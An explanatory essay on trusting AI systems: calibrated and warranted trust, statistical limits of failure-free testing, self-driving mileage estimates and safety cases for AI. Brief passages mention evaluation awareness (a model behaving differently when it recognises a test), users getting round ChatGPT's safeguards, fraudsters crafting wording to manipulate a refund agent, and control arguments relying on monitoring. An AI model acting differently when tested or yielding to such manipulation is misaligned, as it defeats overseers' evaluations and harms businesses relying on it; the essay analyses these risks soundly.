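# Can AI systems earn trust through verifiable reliability, and what evidence would justify deploying them broadly?

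## What trust, reliability and verification mean

Researchers in psychology, engineering, philosophy and law study trust in artificial intelligence. They ask when people depend on AI systems, when they are right to do so, and what evidence could show that they are right. These questions have become practical because businesses and hospitals now use AI for work where a mistake can cost money or hurt someone. Some of that work is done by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software.

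An online retailer might have an agent that reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and decides whether to issue a refund. If the agent handles 95% of requests correctly in a trial, should the retailer let it act alone? Such agents are already on sale. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes agents that look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record with no human involved. A year later, AWS added three more capabilities to its customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

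The figure of 95 in 100 does not answer the question, because it does not show what happened to the other five requests. The agent may have recognised that it could not handle them and passed them to staff, in which case the retailer has little to fear, or it may have sent five refunds to the wrong people. The retailer would also want to know how often its own staff get refunds wrong, and whether the trial resembled an ordinary week. Broad deployment means releasing a system to many users or settings without separate approval of each use. These gaps are a problem for one company with one task, but they are worse in broad deployment because nobody has a full list of what people will ask the system to do.

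### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or an institution when it might fail and the failure would do harm. Reliance is a person's acting on a system's output, whatever their attitude to it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system or institution that justify trusting it.

Trust and reliance can occur without each other. A clerk whose employer requires the refund agent relies on it all day but may think it works badly. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) discusses this situation as "reliance without trust". Conversely, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, an example from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). That review is the source of the most common definition of trust in research on people and AI, according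 to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). Lee and See define trust as an attitude because willingness to use something also depends on workload and self-confidence. The definition above is a little looser, but both separate trust from behaviour. If a retailer reports that its agent has handled a million refunds, that is evidence of heavy reliance, but it doesn't show whether anyone trusts the agent or should.

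Trust also needs something to lose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make this a condition: where a user perceives no risk, there is no trust to speak of. If a member of staff properly checks every refund before the money moves, the retailer barely has to trust the agent. If that person approves whatever appears on the screen, the retailer depends on the agent after all, without ever having decided to. (Some philosophers hold that one can only rely on a machine, as one relies on a stool, and keep the word "trust" for people and institutions.)

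### Calibrated trust

Lee and See described people who had relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. Operators in some paper mills relied too little on automation, rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them.

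Lee and See describe these errors with two terms from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Too much trust encourages misuse, which is relying on automation that cannot do the job, while too little encourages disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have done it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable the system is for the task at hand. The risks are misuse when trust is too high and disuse when it is too low. Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes about as much as capability does. A manager's trust has poor resolution if it is much the same for an agent that gets 99 refunds in 100 right and one that gets 80 right. Lee and See's third requirement is that trust be specific to the task and the time. The manager may have good reason to trust the agent to find an order but much less reason to trust it to judge whether a photograph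 shows real damage, and may need to reassess that trust after a software update.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They accept that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice if people can tell when to depend on it.

### Contracts and warranted trust

Calibration does not specify what a person is trusting the system to do. Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, meaning a particular behaviour that the user expects the system to maintain. The contract may be implicit in everyday use, but anyone discussing the trust has to state it explicitly. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that behaviour. For the refund agent, one contract might be to pay only what the returns policy allows, and another might be to open only the customer record in question. Evidence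 that the agent can keep one contract is not evidence that it can keep the other. Benk and colleagues make the same point with the example of a dentist, whom a patient may trust to perform a root canal but not heart surgery.

"The agent is usually right" is an odd contract because it leaves out which answers are likely to be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that both score 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. One errs at random, while the other errs in a pattern that an explanation reveals, so a user can tell which of its answers to accept. The user therefore has grounds to trust the second model on some cases, but no grounds to trust the first on any. The same holds at 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose one refund agent fails on a random 5 per cent of requests, and another fails on every order paid for with a gift card, which also make up 5 per cent of requests.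 The retailer can send gift-card orders to staff and leave the rest to the second agent, but it can't pick out in advance the requests that the first agent will get wrong.

Jacovi and colleagues define trust in a system as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the system, then changing its actual performance and measuring their trust again. The performance can be changed by handicapping the system or by replacing it with one that is always right. The amount by which trust changes indicates how far it was warranted, and if it doesn't change, it was based on something other than trustworthiness.

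Suppose the refund agent gets 99 decisions in 100 right and explains each one in a courteous, well-organised message. A manager reads thirty of the messages, likes them and lets the agent act alone. An engineer then replaces the agent, without telling the manager, with a version that writes just as well but gets only 80 in 100 right. The manager reads thirty more messages and trusts the agent as much as before. This trust was unwarranted even while the agent was accurate, because it was based on how well the messages were written. Meanwhile, an accountant has been checking a hundred payments a week against the returns policy, and after the switch finds about twenty errors a week instead of one. The accountant may have trusted the original agent no less than the manager did, but the accountant's trust was warranted because it was based on checks that could detect a drop in accuracy.

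The example adapts one from Jacovi and colleagues, in which a user trusts a system because its interface is attractive. A generous budget may pay for both an attractive interface and an accurate model, so the two often occur together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. Fluent prose can mislead in the same way. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, observed that the chatbots of the time wrote highly convincing text but also made up facts, including entire quotations and references.

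Many authors use "calibrated" and "warranted" as near-synonyms, but the manager example shows why the distinction matters. While the agent was good, the manager's trust was calibrated because its level matched the agent's performance, though only by luck. Scharowski and colleagues describe trust as warranted when the AI is trustworthy. By that definition, the manager's trust would count as warranted, even though the causal test is meant to exclude trust that is right only by luck.

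That test is hard to run on a live agent because no retailer wants to degrade one to see who notices. A retailer could, however, show reviewers the output of a deliberately weakened version during a trial. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped. They also limit their definition to AI models and think it is ill-defined for trust in a developer, where intentions and bad luck come into play. A looser form of the question still makes sense for institutions. For example, we can ask whether anybody's trust in an audit would fall if the auditor stopped looking at the books.

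### What a reliability claim has to contain

Warranted trust has to depend on some fact about the system, and very often that fact is its reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably it does what it should under stated conditions over a stated period of use. Guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts an international standard's definition, under which an item is reliable if it can do its job for a set period and in set conditions without failing. A claim of reliability that leaves out the period and conditions is too vague to be useful. "The refund agent is reliable" could mean that it handled one week of simple returns, in English, from honest customers, or that it handled a year that included the January rush, two changes to the returns policy and a steady trickle of fraud. An agent that managed the first might well fail at the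 second.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. By their standard, an agent that pays the correct refund after opening a stranger's file has failed because it breached someone's privacy, but an agent that sees it lacks the information and hands the case to a person has succeeded. Under this standard, the trial's score of 95 could rise to 100 or fall to 80.

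The operating domain is the set of tasks and conditions for which someone has approved the system and to which its evidence applies. For the refund agent, this might be orders under $200, in two languages, through one payment provider. A request in a third language falls outside that domain, so the 95 figure does not apply to it.

A failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind per unit of use, and the amount of use is called the exposure. Exposure for a car is usually measured in miles; for agents, Pan and colleagues suggest hours of work or calls to other software. An agent that issues 50 wrong refunds in a month has a failure rate of 5 per cent if it handled 1,000 requests and 0.05 per cent if it handled 100,000. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or, in the case of a near miss, could easily have done so. Incident reports are useful for learning what can go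 wrong, but they don't give a rate without the exposure. Pan and colleagues looked at 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars from four companies in California dropped out of self-driving mode. The companies ranked in a different order by raw count than by count per mile.

A single success rate does not fully describe reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and warns that making a system more capable does not automatically make it more reliable. The erratic agent and the gift-card agent differ in consistency. If each is given the same request ten times, the erratic agent gets all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming its errors are independent. The gift-card agent gets all ten right on 95 per cent of requests and all ten wrong on the rest.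 Robustness is whether performance holds up when a customer misspells the product or the payment software times out, and predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail.

Safety brings in the size of the harm. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

Expected harm is the chance that the system breaks a rule multiplied by the average harm when it does. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 500 wrong, at $40 per error, the monthly loss is $20,000, which may be less than the agent saves in wages. If five of those errors are refunds of $5,000 each, the loss rises to $44,800, and one per cent of the errors account for more than half of it. Pan and colleagues think this lopsided pattern is common among agents. A trial of 100 requests would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one of the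 $5,000 errors.

### What makes a claim verifiable

A claim is verifiable if someone can check it without taking the developer's word for it. The value of such a check depends on who can do it, what access they have, and whether others can repeat it.

If a vendor only states that its agent gets 95 refunds in 100 right, a retailer cannot check the claim. If the vendor releases the test requests and lets outsiders run the agent on them, anyone can check the figure, but only for those requests. The retailer's own payment records are better evidence because they come from its own customers. To use them, the retailer needs a log that links each request to the version of the agent, the tools and permissions involved, and what happened to the money. Pan and colleagues describe a record of this kind and add that sensitive content can stay protected as long as enough remains to reconstruct the event.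 An outside auditor would need the same log, the returns policy, and some assurance that the retailer had not left out weeks when the agent performed badly.

Most users will never do any of this. They rely on an expert's judgement, or on results from actual use or test sets, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that they are then really trusting the evaluation. Data from actual use resemble the task most closely, but nobody controls what they contain. A test set can check one contract at a time, such as equal treatment of two groups, but may look little like the requests that come in. Either kind of evaluation is useful only to the extent that it can fail a system that cannot keep the contract.

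A language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, so repeating a test of an agent should reproduce its success rate, within the margin that chance allows, but not necessarily every answer. That margin is wide with 100 requests, where a score of 95 is compatible with a true rate of about 89 to 98 per cent. The second test must also be on the same agent. Pan and colleagues hold that when a prompt, model, tool or policy changes, the old evidence may no longer be valid and someone must retest whatever the change affects. If a vendor updates its model every few weeks and keeps no old versions, nobody can rerun last month's test on the same agent, even if last month's figure was true.

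People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what could earn an AI system their trust. Some would extend trust as a system builds a measured record of few failures over extensive use in real conditions. Others want a mathematical proof or a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A third group would trust the institutions accountable for AI systems and only rely on the systems themselves. Others think none of this is enough yet for the most capable systems, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, which can make its behaviour in the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

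## The case for trusting a measured record

Supporters of a measured record would trust an AI system once it had done its job for long enough, in real conditions, with few enough failures. They point out that people already trust lifts, aircraft and medicines without understanding them. Passengers don't need to know how a lift's brakes work, because lifts have carried people for generations with few recorded accidents. They argue that if an AI system had a comparable record, people wouldn't need to know how its neural network reaches an answer.

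Counting a system's failures has advantages over explaining how it works. The count includes failures from causes that no engineer thought of, and it allows a comparison with human workers, whose reasoning cannot be inspected either. Trust based on an up-to-date count is also warranted, because the count would rise if the system got worse. Some complex software has earned a good record. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990 (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*).

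New systems are harder to judge because they have no record yet. Strigini (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that accident statistics show most large airliners turned out to be safe, but a regulator has to judge a new type before it has any statistics. According to *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft systems, British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight software, although their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify that software. The first passengers on each type therefore flew without the record that leads people to trust aircraft today.

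### The failure-free test

The simplest record to analyse is one with no failures in it. Suppose a car has a probability p of failing on each mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of n clean miles in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If that chance is 5 per cent or less, a clean record would be a surprise from a car that fails at rate p or worse. Statisticians then have 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

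n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. A system that did not meet this standard would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. However, passing does not mean that a system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard.

For many business uses, the number of trials needed is manageable. The refund agent described earlier handled 10,000 requests a month, and five of them, or one in 2,000, ended in a mistaken refund of $5,000. To show that a new agent makes this mistake less often, a retailer would need 6,000 requests without one, which would take less than three weeks at the same volume. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same test to software that uses language models to turn plain English into formal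 engineering models. An automatic checker found no errors in the final output of any of the 604 test cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That figure holds only for the mixture of cases and language models in the trial.

Road deaths are much rarer than bad refunds. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, the company furthest along, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads by 2020.

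The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that no one dies. If one person does, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked two harder questions: how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that it is 20 per cent better than human drivers.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
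|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The estimate takes so long because its precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of miles. A margin of 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The figures in the last column assume a fleet that really is 20 per cent better and has an 80 per cent chance of proving it. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, that chance would be no better than even. A fleet that was only 5 per cent better would need 215 billion miles. Similarly, halving the difference between two AI agents quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine full runs of a benchmark per agent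 to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

Derek Jones, another member of the mailing list, thought the resulting timescales were silly, since nothing limits a company to 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to begin mass operation, not whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe enough. Jones's fleet could answer only the second question. I think both are right, which is awkward for supporters of a measured record, because the quickest way to get evidence about very rare harms is to deploy the system widely, and the evidence was supposed to justify that deployment.

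### Failures too rare to measure

Aircraft safety engineers had reached a similar conclusion more than twenty years earlier. The usual requirement for critical equipment on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with equipment that just met this standard would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

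They asked what a clean record says about the future. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, what is the chance that it runs for another t? Their answer uses Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they treated every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ clean hours, the updated probability density is t₀e^(−λt₀), which gives most weight to low rates. At any one rate the chance of surviving t more hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the updated beliefs gives

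P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting a further million. To establish an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

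Littlewood and Strigini admitted that nobody is quite so ignorant, so they tried more realistic priors. Suppose an engineer has tested a program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the engineer can conclude this only by having given the program a 46 per cent chance before the test began, so the test added just four percentage points. They found the same problem with a developer's reputation. If a method has produced a good system n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with ten successes out of ten therefore has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, and the remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion.

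Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA with classical statistics. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

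Butler and Finelli also looked at two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. When they did this for six experimental programs, they found that the last bug they needed to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But showing that the failures are independent takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. A retailer who has three language models vote on each refund should expect the same problem, since the models may well fail on the same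 requests.

Despite these results, engineers can measure the reliability of some important software. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 16 days for a system that acts once a month. Many AI agents are closer to that system than to a flight computer that acts ten times a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now whether right answers could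 be distinguished from wrong ones in those tests.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas assume that trials are independent, that the software stays the same, that use resembles the test, and that somebody notices the failures. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If a company's evidence is too weak to support its claim even when every assumption holds, the claim is certainly too optimistic. Updating an AI system every few weeks makes all four assumptions harder to satisfy.

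A test of 1,000 runs is much weaker evidence if it consists of 20 tasks repeated 50 times, because the runs are not independent. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, reran fresh agents on tasks that had gone wrong, with the same feedback. The paired runs ended the same way in 54 of 60 cases with Claude Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 with Sonnet 5.5. This consistency helps make the benchmark repeatable, but it also means that a rerun adds less information than a new task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) used the same 24 tasks across several models and faults, so it grouped its trials by task before drawing conclusions.

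Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how much a little dependence between tests can weaken a reliability assessment. They added one number to the standard model, the probability that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case, every trial has the same result as the first, so a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has almost a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many there are. They then considered assessors who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that results were clustered in some such way. On the most cautious reading of those beliefs, confidence in the system rose as clean tests accumulated, peaked and then fell towards zero. It fell because, after a long enough run of perfect results, tests that are too easy become a better explanation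 than a system that is that good.

An update makes errors cluster even more because it reaches every copy of a model at once. If the update introduces a fault, a thousand copies will all make the same mistake on the same kind of request, whereas the mistakes of a thousand clerks who each have a bad day are scattered.

**Unchanged software.** Pan and colleagues ask for new tests of whatever an update affects. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter, counting only tests of the same version, so a vendor that updates its model monthly never has more than a month's record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) lists software updates, which may come weekly, first among the reasons to doubt calculations like Kalra and Paddock's.

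Discarding the whole record after each update seems wasteful when the new version is probably better. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much the old miles count towards approving the new version. In their example, 69 million clean miles are enough to approve the old version of a car. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had good independent reasons to trust the old design but has only a fairly confident comparison to support the new one. The value of an old record therefore depends on how well a developer can show that an update did no harm, which is hard to show for a retrained neural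 network.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright on how to count test results after a failure has been found and the fault fixed. They showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero, even though starting again is the natural response and looks strict.

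Even a small move outside the operating domain can remove most of a clean record's value as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a mild case, in which an unchanged car stays in the same city and moves from winter to summer. Even with an assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones. Comparisons with people can also mismatch conditions. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering human baseline, for example by comparing a car's record on easy roads with a human average that includes hard ones. Updating an AI agent can change its use as well as the system, because people give more capable models harder work. Last year's record on simple refunds is weak evidence about how the agent will handle this year's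 disputes with suppliers.

Some failures are harder to notice than a car crash, since a wrong refund may look exactly like a right one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested agents on customer-service tasks with rules to follow. A cheaper model succeeded in about 30 per cent of single attempts at airline tasks, but completed only 8 per cent of the tasks correctly in all five attempts. When an agent broke a rule, it did not trigger a software error, so an operator looking only for error messages would have missed the violation.

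A log can also record a failure without showing what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out a manoeuvre. The monitor can brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger. If the log records only "failure", an assessor cannot tell which happened. Salako and Muhammad found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Updates also matter, because staff learn to recognise the mistakes of the version they know, and a new version may make different ones.

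### Making a short record count for more

Few people who favour a measured record would rely only on miles driven without failure. Kalra and Paddock also called for simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, while warning that some uncertainty would remain. There are three main ways to reduce the amount of real-world operation needed.

One is to give credit for what engineers knew before the car went on the road. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious form of Bayesian inference for this. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. In their main example, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets a target failure rate ε, which is 100 times better than the human rate p. In the worst case, all the remaining probability sits right at the human rate. After n clean miles,

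odds that the car is safe enough ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident has odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95 per cent. The clean miles therefore have to multiply the odds by only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10 per cent has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million. The method also requires many more miles than Kalra and Paddock's when the record is bad. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles to support the claim that a car is 20 per cent better than human drivers, while theirs requires 5 billion.

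The whole saving depends on the 90 per cent figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system, separate from the neural network, that engineers can check by conventional means. For the refund agent, the equivalent might be a fixed limit in the payment software. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested such controls, which block a known forbidden action every time. But a payment limit justifies confidence only that the agent won't make oversized payments. For a general-purpose model with no such barrier, I doubt anyone could defend a figure like 90 per cent for very rare failures.

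Earlier operation can also justify a gradual expansion. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme in which a company begins with a small deployment and uses each clean period to support a claim about the next one. Small steps help because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with a clean record of t₀ hours has only an even chance of doubling it, but a 91 per cent chance of extending it by a tenth.

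Another way is to count milder failures, which happen more often. In an earlier discussion on the same mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. A test of about a million miles would be enough, and a hundred cars could drive that in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

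I find Bishop's argument fairly convincing for cars, but it assumes the ratio of crashes to deaths is about the same for machines as for people. A driverless car might have fewer scrapes in car parks and more collisions at speed. The ratio is even less certain for an AI agent, because no physical factor like a seat belt links the rate of small mistakes to the rate of large ones. An agent that rarely gets the postage wrong may still send $5,000 to a fraudster. Zhao and colleagues similarly consider the trend in how often human drivers take over from a self-driving car useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether the car is safe.

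The remaining way is to concentrate testing on situations where failures are likely. Suppose a child runs into the road once in every 100,000 miles, and a car fails to stop once in every 1,000 such cases. The car then fails once per 100 million miles, and ruling out a higher rate through ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles without a failure. Testers who stage or simulate the event need only 3,000 trials without a failure, and can then multiply the failure rate they measure by how often the event occurs on real roads. This is a form of importance sampling, in which statisticians test rare situations more often than they occur and then weight the results to match their natural frequency.

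The saving is enormous, but the tester has to know which situations are dangerous and how common they are, and any simulation has to match real road conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario-based testing still lacks firm rules for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and judging how far to trust the simulator. Road engineers can at least use decades of crash data to list dangerous situations. For a general-purpose AI agent, much of that list would be guesswork, and any situation left off it would go untested.

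## The case for demanding an argument or a proof before release

A measured record comes too late for the first people a system harms. If a faulty self-driving car kills someone in its first month, recording the death helps protect only later passengers. Many people therefore think a developer should have to show why a system is acceptably safe before the public depends on it. They want test results and an explanation of why those results should hold in use.

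In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should bear this burden once a system is capable of serious harm. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better structural theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They also doubt that testers can find every weakness before the public does. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release.

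In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that aircraft engineers already make a safety argument before release. Airlines can fly a new aircraft because its designers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing a propeller against bird strikes is only one step in that argument.

### How a safety case works

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Waymo has made one for its robotaxis.

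A safety case begins with a top claim, which states what the system will not do, in what setting and for how long. An argument divides this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and divides those further until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test result or a code inspection, to support it. Every division depends on the assumption that it leaves nothing out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to write, includes this assumption as a "side-claim" so that reviewers can challenge it.

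A "defeater" is a doubt that could defeat part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

Suppose a retailer wants its refund agent to act alone for six months on orders under $200, at 10,000 requests a month. Its top claim is that wrong refunds will cost less than $30,000 a month. It tries the agent on 1,000 past requests, and the agent wrongly pays 50 of them, by an average of $30. Allowing for chance, the retailer makes three sub-claims:

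| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No order loses more than $200 | The payment software rejects any larger refund | A log shows two refunds of $150 on one order (rebutting) |
| The agent wrongly pays at most 7% of requests | 50 errors in 1,000 trial requests | The staff who marked the trial had read the agent's explanations and may have missed errors (undermining) |
| Wrong refunds average at most $40 | An average of $30 in the trial | Fraudsters will ask for the maximum (undercutting) |

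The argument is that 10,000 × 0.07 × $40 = $28,000. The retailer can address the first two doubts by making the software total all the refunds on an order and by having someone mark the trial again without seeing the explanations.

The case is weakest on the third doubt. The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but customers wrote the past ones for a human reader. Once a fraudster finds wording that persuades the agent, others can copy it, and 500 false claims of $200 would add $100,000 to the month's losses. A larger trial on past requests would not help, because nobody wrote them to fool this agent.

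A better repair is for the payment software to stop the agent on any day when its refunds exceed the usual total by $500. That limits the extra loss to about $15,000 a month, so the retailer can defend a top claim of about $43,000. If the retailer decides that this is too much, the safety case has been useful, because the retailer would have expected a loss of only about $15,000 from the trial alone.

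### Paper safety

The author of a safety case usually wants the system released and may look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Engineers had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and this assumption had made them careless about the argument.

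Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise, confirming what everyone already believes. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI could become this kind of exercise too, because most are started after the model is finished, when the developer argues that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it. They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

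They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. Engineers list the hazards before they design the system, remove or reduce each one, and record who accepted the remaining risk. They keep revising the case until the system is retired. A retailer that had listed fraud as a hazard at the start would have built the daily limit before running the trial. This answers much of Greenblatt's objection, but an author who starts early still wants to reach a particular conclusion, so somebody else has to review the case.

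### Safety cases for advanced AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They described four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it.
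- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as systems became more powerful. To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, testers list ways in which the model or its users could cause one and design simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. The testers then train the model on these tasks. If it still fails, they infer that it could not carry out the plans. The inference works only if the testers are about as inventive as the people who will later use the model, and the ChatGPT example suggests that this is hard to achieve.

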